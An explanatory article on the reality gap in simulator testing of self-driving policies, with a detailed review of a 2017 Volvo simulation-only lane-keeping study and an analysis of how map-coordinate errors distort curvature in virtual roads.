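# How far simulator tests of self-driving policies predict real driving

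## What a driving simulator computes and what it is asked to show

A driving simulator is a computer program that replaces the road, the traffic and usually the car, so that developers can test driving software without endangering anyone. The software under test is a driving policy, which Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, defines as the mapping from sensor inputs to actuator outputs. The policy takes in camera images, and often laser or radar measurements, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. A modular policy has separate programs for detecting objects, planning a path and following it. An end-to-end policy is a neural network that turns images directly into commands.

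Developers use simulators mainly because the situations that matter come up too slowly on real roads. Chakra cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and possibly hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety through road driving alone. In a simulator, an engineer can have a pedestrian step out in heavy rain on demand, and can repeat the event exactly after every change to the policy. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020), which describes an open-source simulator built on the Unity game engine, counts this repeatability among the main advantages over road testing. It is hard, however, to predict how the car will behave on the road from how the policy behaved in the simulator. Engineers call the difference between a simulated execution and the corresponding real one the reality gap.

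### One time step

A simulator advances time in small steps. At each step, it draws the image the car's camera would record from the car's current position. The policy takes that image and returns a command. A vehicle model calculates how the car moves under the command, a traffic model moves the other road users, and the simulator draws the next image from the car's new position. Engineers call this a closed-loop test because the policy's output changes its next input. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which describes a photorealistic simulator, uses nearly this order. Its policy returns a short planned trajectory instead of pedal and steering commands, and the other vehicles respond to the test car by fixed rules for following and changing lanes.

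In symbols, one step is

$o_t = g(s_t), \quad a_t = \pi(o_t), \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world at step $t$ (where every vehicle is, how fast it is moving, how wet the road is), $o_t$ is the image and $a_t$ the command. Only $\pi$, the policy, will go into the real car. The image model $g$ and the motion model $f$ stay behind, yet the test result depends on all three.

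Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the timing of such a cycle in *VehDyn*. They connected CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine, to CarSim, a program that calculates vehicle motion. CARLA sends the throttle, brake and steering commands, CarSim calculates the car's response and returns its new position and orientation, and CARLA places the car there and draws the next frame. The commands came from a path-following controller, which the policy would replace in a policy test. CarSim calculates 2,000 times a second and CARLA draws 30 images a second, so there are about 67 calculations per image. At 20 metres per second, the car moves one centimetre per calculation and 67 centimetres per image.

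Both programs ran on one clock, so every image belonged to a known vehicle state. A game engine does not guarantee this by default. The Unity manual page *Fixed updates* gives an example with 50 physics updates and about 128 images a second, where a physics update falls on every second or third image. Unless the developer adds interpolation, a policy that reads every image will get some in which the car has not moved. When drawing is the slower process, Unity runs several physics updates together to catch up, but only up to a set limit. A careless set-up can therefore make a test result depend on the speed of the computer.

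The alternative to a closed loop is an open-loop test, in which developers run the policy over a fixed recording and compare its commands with the recorded ones. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image still comes from the recording, and the mistake counts as one small error. In a closed loop, the next image shows the view from slightly too far left, and the policy's response to it determines whether the car drifts back or leaves the lane. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a tool with a replay mode and a closed-loop mode. In replay, the simulated car follows a recorded trajectory frame by frame, so that developers can compare the simulated images with the original footage. In closed-loop mode, a steering network called DAVE-2 controls the car, which may go where the recording car never went. According to *Point as Skeleton* (2026), simulators built from recordings have difficulty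 faithfully drawing areas that the original cameras never covered.

### Game engines and vehicle-dynamics tools

The simulators in common use come from two trades, one of which is game development. A game engine, as *Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Game Engine* (2018) describes it, combines a renderer that draws the scene, a physics engine that handles collisions, and a scene graph that keeps track of models, scripts and sound. It draws scenes well, but its vehicle can be quite crude, which is reasonable for a game. The ready-made wheel described in Unity's *WheelCollider* consists of a spring and a damper, a single ray pointing down to find the ground, and a friction rule based on how much the tyre slips. According to Unity's *Wheel colliders*, a user can build a simple vehicle without understanding how a real one works.

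Vehicle-dynamics simulators began as tools for designing suspensions, steering and brakes. The best known is CarMaker, from the German company IPG Automotive. The company's 2019 sales brochure, *Vehicle Dynamics*, lists 19 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move) for the vehicle model, extendable to 40, with separate models for tyres, suspension, steering, brakes, powertrain and aerodynamics. These are the vendor's figures, and they measure the model's detail, not its accuracy. Outside the company, *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) also credits CarMaker with a very accurate vehicle model, and credits CARLA and another tool, Virtual Test Drive, with detailed sensors and visualisation. These judgements come from a short overview of tools and are not backed by measurements.

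The detail of the vehicle model matters most near the limits of tyre grip. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses CarMaker's model because emergency braking and skidding are non-linear, meaning the car's response is no longer proportional to the command. Wang and colleagues describe an error that no one would notice by eye, in which a lane change follows a plausible path but requires more sideways acceleration than the tyres could supply. They also point out that developers never intended the vehicle models in game-engine simulators as a reference for dynamics. A simple model may work well for gentle lane keeping on a dry road.

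Users can combine programs with different strengths. Rong and colleagues gave their Unity-based simulator only a basic vehicle model, but added a standard interface for connecting an external one. When programs are coupled, each has its own representation of the road, so some changes must be made in both. To simulate a wet street, Wang and colleagues had to make it look wet in CARLA and separately lower the friction in CarSim. The way simulators generate images is also changing fast. *Point as Skeleton* cites Waymo World Model and GAIA-3 as signs of a move towards using neural networks to generate them.

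### Which parts are real

Many tests mix simulated and real parts, so calling a whole test "simulated" or "real" often hides which parts are which. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a test set-up into six parts and classifies each as simulated, real or a blend. The scenario is the road and the environmental conditions. The actors are the other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and their behaviour. Perception covers the sensors and the observations they deliver. Localization is the estimate of the car's own position and state. Actuation means steering, braking, throttle and the resulting motion. Control hardware and software means the driving software and the computer it runs on.

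Engineers have older names for common combinations of real and simulated parts. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs in an entirely simulated environment. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical component, such as an electronic control unit. On IPG Automotive's steering test benches, for example, the physical part may be the steering controller alone, the controller with its motor, or the complete system from steering wheel to gear, while the CarMaker software simulates the rest of the car. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole physical vehicle drives while some or all of its surroundings are simulated.

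Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran one small-scale car and its Unity model through four arrangements, which makes the differences easy to see:

| Arrangement | What the policy receives | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated camera and depth images | A simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated images, drawn from the real car's tracked position | The real car |
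| Mixed reality | Real images with virtual objects added | The real car |
| Real driving | Real images | The real car |

In all four arrangements the policy ran on the same workstation, to keep delays comparable, so the "real" drives did not test a computer on board the car. Developers can also remove part of the driving system from a test. Rong and colleagues describe feeding a planner the exact positions of surrounding objects, taken straight from the simulator. This tests the planner as if perception were perfect, so it doesn't show how the planner copes with a missed pedestrian.

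### Fidelity, validity and the two ways to be wrong

Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. A tyre model can have high fidelity on dry asphalt and low fidelity on ice. Realism is a looser word for resemblance to real images, traffic or behaviour. Driving footage can look realistic even when the motion it shows has low fidelity. Wang and colleagues tested twelve video world models, which are neural networks that generate driving footage. Scores for visual quality correlated only weakly with scores for how well the car's motion obeyed vehicle dynamics. The result does not carry over directly to CARLA or Unity because the study tested generated video, but it is a good reason to distrust claims that a simulator is accurate because its images look real.

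A simulated result is valid for a stated claim about real driving, under stated conditions, if it supports that claim. A simulator with cartoonish trees could therefore be valid for a claim about stopping distances when a photorealistic one with a poor tyre model is not. In the 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly divide the reality gap into a perception gap, where simulated sensors differ from real ones, an actuation gap, where the vehicle's motion differs, and a behaviour gap, where the policy drives differently as a result.

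Developers usually want a test to give a verdict, a pass or fail under a fixed criterion such as "the car stays within half a metre of the lane centre". A policy that passes in simulation but fails in reality gives the developer false confidence. The reverse is a false alarm, and engineers may spend days looking for a defect that exists only in the simulator.

A single agreement figure can hide the worse of these errors. In an invented set of 100 scenarios, each run in simulation and in reality, the policy passes both times in 80, fails both times in 5, fails only in simulation in 5, and fails only in reality in 10. The verdicts agree in 85% of scenarios, but the simulator misses 10 of the 15 real failures. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) call for benchmarks that publish all four counts.

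### Four uses, and the evidence each needs

How much such errors matter depends on how the developer uses the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses: finding failures, comparing versions of a policy, deciding whether a policy passes or fails, and estimating operational risk.

Finding failures demands the least of a simulator, because engineers can retry each simulated failure on a test track, and a false alarm only uses up some track time. Rong and colleagues, working with researchers at UC Berkeley, ran thousands of generated scenarios on a virtual copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and then picked several to try with a real car. A search like this can show that failures exist, but it can't show that none remain, because there may be failures that the simulator can't produce however long the search runs.

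To compare two versions of a policy, a developer needs the simulator to rank them correctly, even if its absolute numbers are off. A vehicle model that brakes 10% too well may inflate both versions' scores equally and leave their order intact, but if engineers tuned one version in that simulator, the error could favour it. A pass-or-fail decision is more demanding because the simulator must be accurate close to the criterion, and the more serious mistake is to pass a policy that should fail. Regulators have begun to set conditions for this use. UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria.

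Operational risk is how often the policy will crash on the roads where it is meant to drive. To estimate it, the developer has to simulate each scenario accurately and also know how often each one occurs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. If a search through 1,000 scenarios chosen to be difficult yields 30 crashes, the 3% reflects how the scenarios were chosen and can't be used as a crash rate for real driving. Many simulated successes also don't count as independent evidence when every run shares the same modelling error.

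### From a discrepancy to a changed verdict

Every simulator differs from reality in many ways, most of which may be harmless. A difference makes the test's verdict wrong only if it changes how the policy drives or how the car responds by enough to move the result across the criterion. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain from discrepancy to behaviour to verdict, and argue that each link needs its own evidence.

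The size of a simulator error, in milliseconds or pixels, is not enough to determine whether it changes a test result. In a hypothetical test, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes for a stationary vehicle and stops 0.6 metres short of it in the simulator. If the real brakes respond 50 milliseconds later than the simulated ones, the real car travels one metre further and hits the vehicle. Had the car stopped five metres short in the simulator, the same delay would have left it four metres clear, and it would still have passed. A wrong shade of sky in the camera image may have no effect on the brake command, in which case correcting it would make the image more realistic without changing the result.

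### What researchers have measured so far

The 2026 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues is a systematic mapping, a survey that sorts and counts publications. A search of the Scopus database on 4 May 2026 returned 4,195 records. Removing records from venues without verifiable peer review left 3,186, and screening for studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in testing left 235.

CARLA appears most often, in 45 studies, followed by IPG CarMaker and Unity with 16 each. These counts do not measure quality, or even popularity in industry. The search covered only English-language, peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards, which left out industrial reports, and the screening discarded papers that used a simulator without addressing the gap between simulation and reality.

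Of the studies, 179 (76%) propose some way to mitigate the gap, while 56 only measure it. Among those that address a single aspect of the gap, 84 deal with perception and 21 with actuation (vehicle motion). These counts show where researchers have worked, not where the gap is widest or whether the mitigations succeed. Of the studies that only mitigate, 15 contain no substantive evaluation.

For the chain from discrepancy to verdict, the metrics are the most informative part. Lambertenghi and colleagues group the relevant ones into four families:

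| Metric family | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor and perception comparison | 107 |
| Driving behaviour and trajectory | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics and actuation | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 of the 235 studies report metrics from two or more families; nine use at least three, and three use all four. With metrics from only one family, it is hard to connect a sensor error to a change in driving, or a change in driving to a crash. Even a study that reports both image similarity and collision rate may not test whether one affects the other, and the data the reviewers extracted do not show how many studies did. Eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates, the figures closest to a test verdict.

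## The 2017 Volvo lane-keeping study, a test run only in simulation

In 2017 two master's students at Volvo Cars, Christopher Innocenti and Henrik Lindén, trained a neural network to steer a car from a single greyscale camera and tested it entirely in simulators. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues, 2017) reported good driving on about 84 km of virtual Swedish road. The study is dated, since the network is tiny by the standards of late 2026 and the simulated images were crude. It is still useful because it used both Unity and CarMaker, involved no real car, and is small enough to follow from the training data to the final results. The master's thesis behind the paper, *Imitation learning for vision-based lane keeping assistance* (Lindén and Innocenti, 2017), gives details that the paper leaves out, a few of which change what the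 paper's results mean.

### Learning to steer from recorded driving

Volvo had five years of logs from test expeditions, with front-camera video and steering wheel angles. The students selected highway and country driving in Sweden and Norway and left out lane changes and slow traffic. This gave them about 2.5 million images, each paired with the human driver's steering angle. Training a policy to reproduce the driver's angle from the image is called imitation learning.

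Most of the pairs came from a car going straight, and a network can do well on data like that by hardly steering. The students therefore sorted the pairs by wheel angle into 18,000 narrow bins and kept at most 10,000 in each. About 1.4 million pairs remained. Innocenti and colleagues put this at 27 hours of driving, but at their stated rate of 20 images a second it comes to a little over 19 hours.

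The same wheel angle turns different car models by different amounts, so the students trained the network to output the curvature of the car's path instead. They converted one to the other with a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{\sin(\alpha)}{L}$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle of the front wheel, $L$ the distance between the axles and $r$ the radius of the turn. If the axles are 3 metres apart and the front wheel turns by one degree, the curvature is about 0.0058 per metre, which corresponds to a turn radius of 172 metres. The formula ignores tyre slip and is only an approximation.

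The network had about 265,000 parameters and a layout close to that of PilotNet, an earlier steering network from Nvidia. Preprocessing cropped out much of the sky and the car's bonnet and shrank the image. Five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and four fully connected layers then reduced the image to one number, the curvature. Training adjusted the parameters to minimise the squared difference between this number and the human driver's curvature. The network processed each image with no memory of earlier ones.

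Nvidia had used three cameras to collect its training images, and its researchers had suggested that one would not be enough to keep a car well positioned. A camera on a well-driven car records almost only good positions, so a network trained on its images may not produce the right command once the car has drifted. More recordings of good driving can't show whether one camera is enough, so the students needed a closed-loop test.

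### Two real roads, rebuilt from coordinates

The students used Unity for informal trials, with roads from a ready-made package. The car drove on a six-lane highway at 100 km/h and on a winding country road at 50 to 70 km/h. The students judged the driving mainly by watching it.

The students took their measurements in CarMaker, on simulated roads that followed the geometry of two real ones. These were about 50 km of Riksväg 160, a two-lane country road in south-west Sweden, and about 34 km of a route around Gothenburg that Volvo called Drive Me. (The thesis gives the lengths as 53 and 30 km.) The students took the road shapes from Google Maps coordinates and did not compare them with a survey of either road. They drove Riksväg 160 at a constant 70 km/h in simulated darkness, and the Drive Me route in daylight at the speed limits.

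The coordinates supplied the bends of Riksväg 160 but little else, so most of the scenery the policy drove through did not exist along the real road. CarMaker's users had to model houses and trees by hand. The students also removed two roundabouts from the simulated road because they wanted only highway and country driving. For future work, Lindén and Innocenti suggest adding landmarks, other vehicles and weather effects.

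### Keeping the lane

Each lane was 3.75 metres wide and the simulated car about 2 metres, so a perfectly centred car would have about (3.75 − 2) / 2 = 0.875 metres free on each side. Innocenti and colleagues found that the car stayed at least roughly half a metre from both markings 95% of the time, which puts it within about 0.375 metres of the lane centre. This is the study's most reliable result because it comes directly from logged distances and doesn't depend on adjustable settings.

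They also defined a lane-position penalty. Let $d$ be the distance from the side of the car to a lane marking, and $w$ the width of a strip inside that marking where the penalty applies. Within the strip, the penalty is

$(\beta w)^{d/w} - \beta d$

A car over the marking gets the full penalty of 1. The penalty falls across the strip to 0 at the inner edge and stays at 0 to the middle of the lane. The setting $\beta$ controls how steeply it falls. With a strip of 0.4 metres and $\beta = 0.1$, a car 0.2 metres from the marking gets a penalty of $0.04^{0.5} - 0.02 = 0.18$. At the same position, the penalty is 0.43 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.06 if $\beta$ is 0.01.

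Innocenti and colleagues report that, with a 0.4-metre strip, the car was well positioned about 99% of the time, and that the remaining 1% came from cutting corners in sharp bends. The percentage looks like 100 minus the average penalty per time step, which is how the thesis scores a drive, rather than a share of time. Lindén and Innocenti report in the thesis that the car was well positioned 94 to 99% of the time depending on $\beta$, but $\beta$ only sets how heavily time inside the strip counts, so the share of time spent there cannot depend on it. If the figure is based on the average penalty, the remaining 1% could mean that the car was over the marking for 1% of the drive, or that it was 0.2 metres away from the marking for more than 5% of the drive.

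The thesis's result for the Drive Me route is easier to interpret. The average penalty was about 1% even with the strip width set to zero, where the formula penalizes the car only for being over a marking. The car must therefore have been partly outside its lane for about 1% of the drive, or some 12 to 15 seconds in total. Lindén and Innocenti attribute this to corner cutting and consider it acceptable because most people drive that way. They may well be right about the driving, but the policy failed on this road under the criterion "the car stays in its lane", and they did not set a criterion in advance.

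The strip width has a similar problem. Lindén and Innocenti wanted to set it from logged drives by real people, some good and some bad, but had no access to real vehicle tests. Instead, they watched the simulated car, judged that it drove well, and reasoned that a sensible width would give it a low penalty. The resulting score depends on their impression of the driving, so it can't be separate evidence that the car drove well.

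### Comfort

The other metric measures discomfort from sideways motion. Innocenti and colleagues took it from earlier work on predicting vehicle motion. It applies the same pair of formulas to sideways acceleration and to jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes:

$(x/g)^2 \text{ below the threshold}, \qquad \left(\frac{5 + (x/g)^2}{6}\right)^6 \text{ at the threshold and above}$

Here $x$ is the size of the acceleration or jerk, and $g$ is the comfort threshold, set at 1.8 (in m/s² for acceleration and m/s³ for jerk). At the threshold, the discomfort is exactly 1. An acceleration of 0.9 m/s² gives a discomfort of $0.9^2/1.8^2 = 0.25$. Tripling the acceleration to 2.7 m/s² brings in the second formula, which gives $(7.25/6)^6$, or about 3.1, roughly twelve times the discomfort at 0.9 m/s².

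Some of this discomfort is due to the road and the speed. At 70 km/h, a car that follows a bend of 210 metres' radius perfectly is already at the threshold. The students therefore compared the policy with an ideal driver on the same roads at the same speeds. According to the thesis, this was CarMaker's built-in driver model, which has complete information about the simulated road. The averages were:

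| Discomfort | Drive Me route | Riksväg 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, policy | 0.1600 | 0.1112 |
| Acceleration, ideal driver | 0.1404 | 0.1039 |
| Jerk, policy | 0.0390 | 0.0335 |
| Jerk, ideal driver | 0.0227 | 0.0070 |

Innocenti and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the ideal driver was about 1.1 times as comfortable as the policy in acceleration and almost 5 times as comfortable in jerk. The factor of almost 5 comes from Riksväg 160 alone, and on the Drive Me route it was 1.7. The ratio is higher on Riksväg 160 because the ideal driver was much smoother there. The policy's jerk score was also slightly better there than on the Drive Me route. All the averages are far below 1, though an average can hide short uncomfortable moments.

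The jerk occurs because a network without memory steers a little too much on one image and a little too little on the next. Innocenti and colleagues got a much smoother ride by making each new command a blend of about 10% of the network's latest output and 90% of the previous command, though they give no figure for the improvement. At 20 images a second, such a blend lags by almost half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about nine metres. A real steering system adds its own delay, and the smoother ride in CarMaker doesn't show whether a real car would stay stable with both.

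### Recovery, and what the network responded to

To test recovery, the students overrode the steering at random moments until the car pointed out of its lane, then handed control back to the policy. The policy steered the car back in both simulators, after swerves in both directions. As far as the students knew, the training data contained no such corrections, and they took the result as evidence against the view that one camera is too few. They did not report the number of attempts or the largest angle from which the car recovered. Human drivers drift and correct slightly all the time, so the recordings may have held more examples of recovery than the students assumed.

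The students also used visual backpropagation, which highlights the parts of an image that most strongly activate the network. In a real image, a CarMaker image and a Unity image, it highlighted similar areas, mainly the lane markings. This makes it less likely that the network was steering by incidental features of the scenery. However, the students compared the images by eye, and two images with the same marking highlighted can still produce different steering commands. They did not compare the commands directly, which they could have done with matched real and simulated images of the same stretch of road.

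### From the simulator to the road

Researchers who move a policy between simulation and reality usually train it on synthetic images and then test it in a real car. In the Volvo study, Innocenti and colleagues did the reverse, training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. They thought a carmaker with a large archive of recorded driving could train networks on it and check each one quickly and cheaply in a simulator before any test with hardware. This works only if networks that do well in the simulator also tend to do well on the road.

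One reason to expect the simulator results to hold on real roads is that the network saw no synthetic images in training, so real roads should be more familiar to it than the simulator was. But the virtual roads had no traffic or bad weather, which made them easier. Nobody measured which effect was larger.

A failure in simulation would have been just as hard to interpret. Hansson (2018), in *Steering Angle Prediction by a Deep Neural Network*, trained two networks on real driving and tested them on a simulated track. The one based on Nvidia's design soon left the road. The other, which had also learned to compress and reconstruct images, completed the lap. Hansson concluded that the second design adapts better to a new kind of image, which does not establish that it drives better.

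One of Lindén and Innocenti's simulator results may also have been a false alarm. They built a version of the network that received several images at once, which should have reduced the jitter, but it drove no better in the simulator. They suspected delays in their connection to the simulator rather than the design. CarMaker ran the vehicle calculation and the camera stream as two unsynchronised programs. The students compared this to real driving, where events also continue before the driver reacts. But the delay in their test depended on their computer and software, and would have been different with a Volvo's camera and steering.

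The study also had no test kept separate from development. Lindén and Innocenti describe running a network in simulation, changing the network, the training or the data in response, and running it again. They did not check CarMaker's vehicle model against measured driving. They say they did no tests in a real vehicle and call such tests the next logical step.

In simulation, a small network trained only on real images steered a car along two long roads and recovered from some disturbances, so the real and synthetic images must have had enough in common for lane keeping. The explanation for the jerk probably holds in a real car too, since a network without memory would also jitter on real images. The results support the thesis's claim that one camera is enough "in simulated environments". The proposal to replace early vehicle tests with simulation is untested, because there was no road result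 to compare with.

A simulation-only test can show that a design is capable of a task under the simulated conditions, expose software faults, and compare versions under identical conditions. It does not estimate how often its results would match those of road tests.

### What came after

The group's later published work went in other directions. Dinh and Dar wrote their thesis, *Imitation learning for autonomous driving using high-level data* (2020), at Zenuity, a driving-software company. Their supervisors included Innocenti and Lennart Svensson, a co-author of the 2017 paper. They replaced camera images with top-down drawings of the lanes and surrounding vehicles, partly because networks that turn images directly into steering are hard to debug and verify. They evaluated the result against recorded data and by visual inspection, again without a road test.

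The 2017 study assumed that a network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. Svensson later helped test this assumption in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024), which compared how three object detectors performed on real images and on computer-generated copies of the same views. One detector lost more than half its accuracy on the copies, while another lost much less. A simulator that is adequate for testing one policy may therefore give misleading results for another.

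Volvo Cars (2025) announced that it was using sensor data to reconstruct incidents such as emergency braking as virtual scenes, then varying them by adding or removing road users. It says it uses these scenes alongside real-world testing, but the announcement contains no measurements of how well the two agree.

Academic benchmarks have changed in a similar way. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilt 15 real intersections in CARLA with 800 traffic scenarios recorded by roadside sensors. The other vehicles replay their recorded paths, so they do not react to the test car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites AlpaSim, a simulator with neural rendering, as an example of closed-loop testing beyond game engines.

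*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a close modern counterpart to the Volvo study. The researchers tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system trained on real driving and already in use on roads, in the simulator AlpaSim, using 433 scenes reconstructed from recordings. Unchanged, openpilot failed 247 scenes, partly because it accepts no route and cannot turn at intersections. It failed 91 after the researchers added a route input and trained it further on human driving logs, and about 35 after they also gave it closed-loop training in the simulator. Four other driving networks that were new to the simulator failed at least half the scenes, and Gao and colleagues warn that such scores "measure the domain gap as much as the planner".

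Their statistics are also far better than the 2017 study's. They repeated the final training three times, gave 95% intervals for differences, and treated small differences as unresolved. They acknowledge using the 433 scenes during development, and they report separate results from a competition's private test. But they did not test in a real car, so the fall from 91 failures to 35 may reflect both better driving and adaptation to the simulator.

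Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, include a check of the images in the test. UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, scored 0.380 for object detection on real images and 0.265 on rendered ones from the recorded path. Rendered images get worse as the car leaves that path, so the testbed marks a step as trusted only while the car stays close to it, within 3 metres sideways and 10 degrees of heading for UniAD. Across four driving networks, 64% of the collisions that were the test car's fault happened in trusted steps, and Li and colleagues report the rest separately. The baseline for trust is the rendered image on the recorded path, where UniAD's detection score is already 30% lower than on real images. The testbed also models the car's motion in less detail than the 2017 CarMaker test did, because it uses a kinematic tracker, which follows the planned path without calculating tyre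 forces.

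## Virtual roads built from map coordinates, checked against surveyed roads

The Volvo students took the shapes of their test roads from Google Maps. Consumer maps are still a common starting point because they are free and cover most public roads. Their coordinates show roughly where a road runs, but a simulation also needs lane widths, slopes and surface grip. If the map lacks these, the developer has to measure them or make them up.

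### From latitude and longitude to a drivable road

Developers first convert latitude and longitude into metres on a flat local grid. Over a few kilometres, a simple formula is good enough:

$x \approx R(\lambda-\lambda_0)\cos\varphi_0, \qquad y \approx R(\varphi-\varphi_0)$

Here $\varphi$ is latitude and $\lambda$ is longitude, both in radians. $\varphi_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are their values at the chosen origin, and $R$ is the Earth's radius. For longer routes, developers use a map projection such as the transverse Mercator, as in *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which describes how to build virtual roads from laser scans. The conversion adds little error, but rounding the coordinates can add more, since a latitude given to five decimal places of a degree may be off by half a metre.

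The next step is to draw a smooth line through the points. Civil engineers lay out roads as straights, circular arcs and clothoids, which are curves that tighten at a steady rate. The standards body ASAM publishes OpenDRIVE, a widely used file format for virtual roads, and its *Introduction to geometries* recommends a clothoid between a straight and an arc. Without one, the curvature jumps, and a car following the line exactly would have to turn its front wheels instantly.

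Map points do not show where a straight ends and a clothoid begins, so many programs instead fit a spline, a chain of cubic curves. OpenDRIVE has a similar element, which ASAM's *Parametric cubic curve* recommends for complex curves generated from measurements. One cubic curve can't follow a long road, so *Automatic Odometry-Less OpenDRIVE Generation From Sparse Point Clouds* (2024) cuts the line into 100-metre pieces. When it fits a curve to each piece, it includes some points from the neighbouring pieces to avoid kinks at the joins.

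The fitted line becomes the road's reference line, and the OpenDRIVE file gives the position of everything else as a distance along it and a distance to the side. Developers add lane widths, markings, the height of the road (elevation) and its sideways tilt (banking). For the surface, ASAM has a second format, OpenCRG, which lays a fine grid of heights along the line. It can represent potholes and cobblestones and store friction values. ASAM released OpenCRG 2.0.0 in January (ASAM, 2026) and OpenDRIVE 1.9.0 in May (ASAM, 2026). According to ASAM's *Road CRG surface*, neither format describes what the surface looks like. A developer working in Unity therefore has to add the asphalt texture that appears in a camera-based policy's images.

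A list of coordinates shows only a road's path from above. It has no lanes, markings, banking, surface or friction, and no elevation unless each point includes a height. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, adds the connections between roads and often the number of lanes, but that number may be wrong. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) reports 20 lane errors in a comparison with aerial images, although lane counts were present throughout the network.

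The last step is to import the road into a simulator, which can introduce more errors. In *Simulation Environment for Safety Assessment of CEAV Deployment in Linden*, Guvenc, Aksun-Guvenc and colleagues (2019) imported OpenStreetMap data for a planned shuttle route in Columbus, Ohio, into a Unity-based simulator and CarMaker. They first corrected the map by hand using satellite images, because OpenStreetMap can have wrong lane counts, wrong intersection shapes and outdated speed limits. They then manually added road signs in Unity and buildings in CarMaker.

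Other imports lose part of the road itself. *TRACE* (2026), which reconstructs crashes in CARLA, uses a convenient conversion from OpenStreetMap that flattens every hill. In *An Old Dog with New Tricks*, Korzelius, Vadranapu and colleagues imported OpenStreetMap roads into CARLA for a test track in Buffalo, New York. Some roads came out incomplete or altered, and an import sometimes took several attempts. They decided that OpenStreetMap was not accurate enough for a useful digital twin (a virtual copy of the site) and used their own laser scans and a Unity-based simulator instead.

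### How half a metre becomes a sharp bend

The policy's steering depends on how sharply the road bends, and small errors in position can turn into large errors in curvature. For a nearly straight road with points a distance $h$ apart, the curvature at point $i$ is approximately

$\kappa_i \approx \frac{y_{i-1} - 2y_i + y_{i+1}}{h^2}$

where $y$ is the sideways position. If each point has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the three errors combine to give a curvature error of

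$\sigma_\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{1+4+1}\;\sigma}{h^2} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{h^2}$

Coordinate errors of 0.5 metres in points 10 metres apart give a false curvature of about 0.012 per metre, equal to that of a bend with a radius of roughly 80 metres. A straight road would become a series of false bends, many of them about that sharp. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, a car following such a bend needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa = 625 \times 0.0122$, or about 7.7 m/s². That is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, so a good policy could leave its lane in the simulator and be falsely marked as failing on a road that is straight in reality.

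Points that are further apart reduce this error but describe real bends less well. On a bend of radius $R$, a straight line between neighbouring points cuts the corner by about $h^2/8R$. The first error shrinks with the square of the spacing, and the second grows with it:

| Spacing | Phantom curvature (per metre) | Sideways acceleration at 90 km/h | Corner cut on a 100-metre bend |
|---|---|---|---|
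| 10 m | 0.012 | 7.7 m/s² | 0.1 m |
| 20 m | 0.003 | 1.9 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| 50 m | 0.0005 | 0.3 m/s² | 3.1 m |

At a spacing of 50 metres, passengers would hardly notice the phantom bends, but the line misses the real bend by most of a lane's width. It also gives the wrong lateral acceleration. A car taking the real bend at 90 km/h needs 6.25 m/s², but on the straight line between two points it needs none, and at the next point the road turns abruptly by 29 degrees. A smooth curve through the same points would follow a long, steady bend much better, but it would still miss a bend that begins and ends between two points.

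Smoothing has the same drawback as wider spacing. If a developer keeps the 10-metre points but replaces each with the average of itself and the two points on each side, the phantom curvature falls from 0.012 to 0.002 per metre, and the acceleration at 90 km/h falls from 7.7 to about 1.3 m/s². But averaging moves the line one metre towards the inside of a 100-metre bend and spreads the start of the bend over about 40 metres. If the real bend starts abruptly, the simulated one is easier to enter, which could give the developer false confidence.

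A developer can't tell from the points alone whether a small wiggle is noise or a real bend, and so has to choose how much to smooth. Railway engineers have the same problem. *Train Localization During GNSS Outages* (2024) warns that closely spaced points can make a spline oscillate, and cites earlier work in which thinning the points before fitting the spline gave the most accurate track curvature.

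The calculation above assumes that the errors of neighbouring points are independent, which they often aren't. If an aerial photograph is placed two metres too far east, every point traced from it is off by the same two metres, and this shift cancels out in the formula. A map can be metres off and still have the correct curvature. Another map, accurate to half a metre, can have many bends that the real road doesn't have. Published accuracy figures usually give only the distance from the true position, so they can't be used directly as $\sigma$ in the formula.

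### Measured errors of maps and scans

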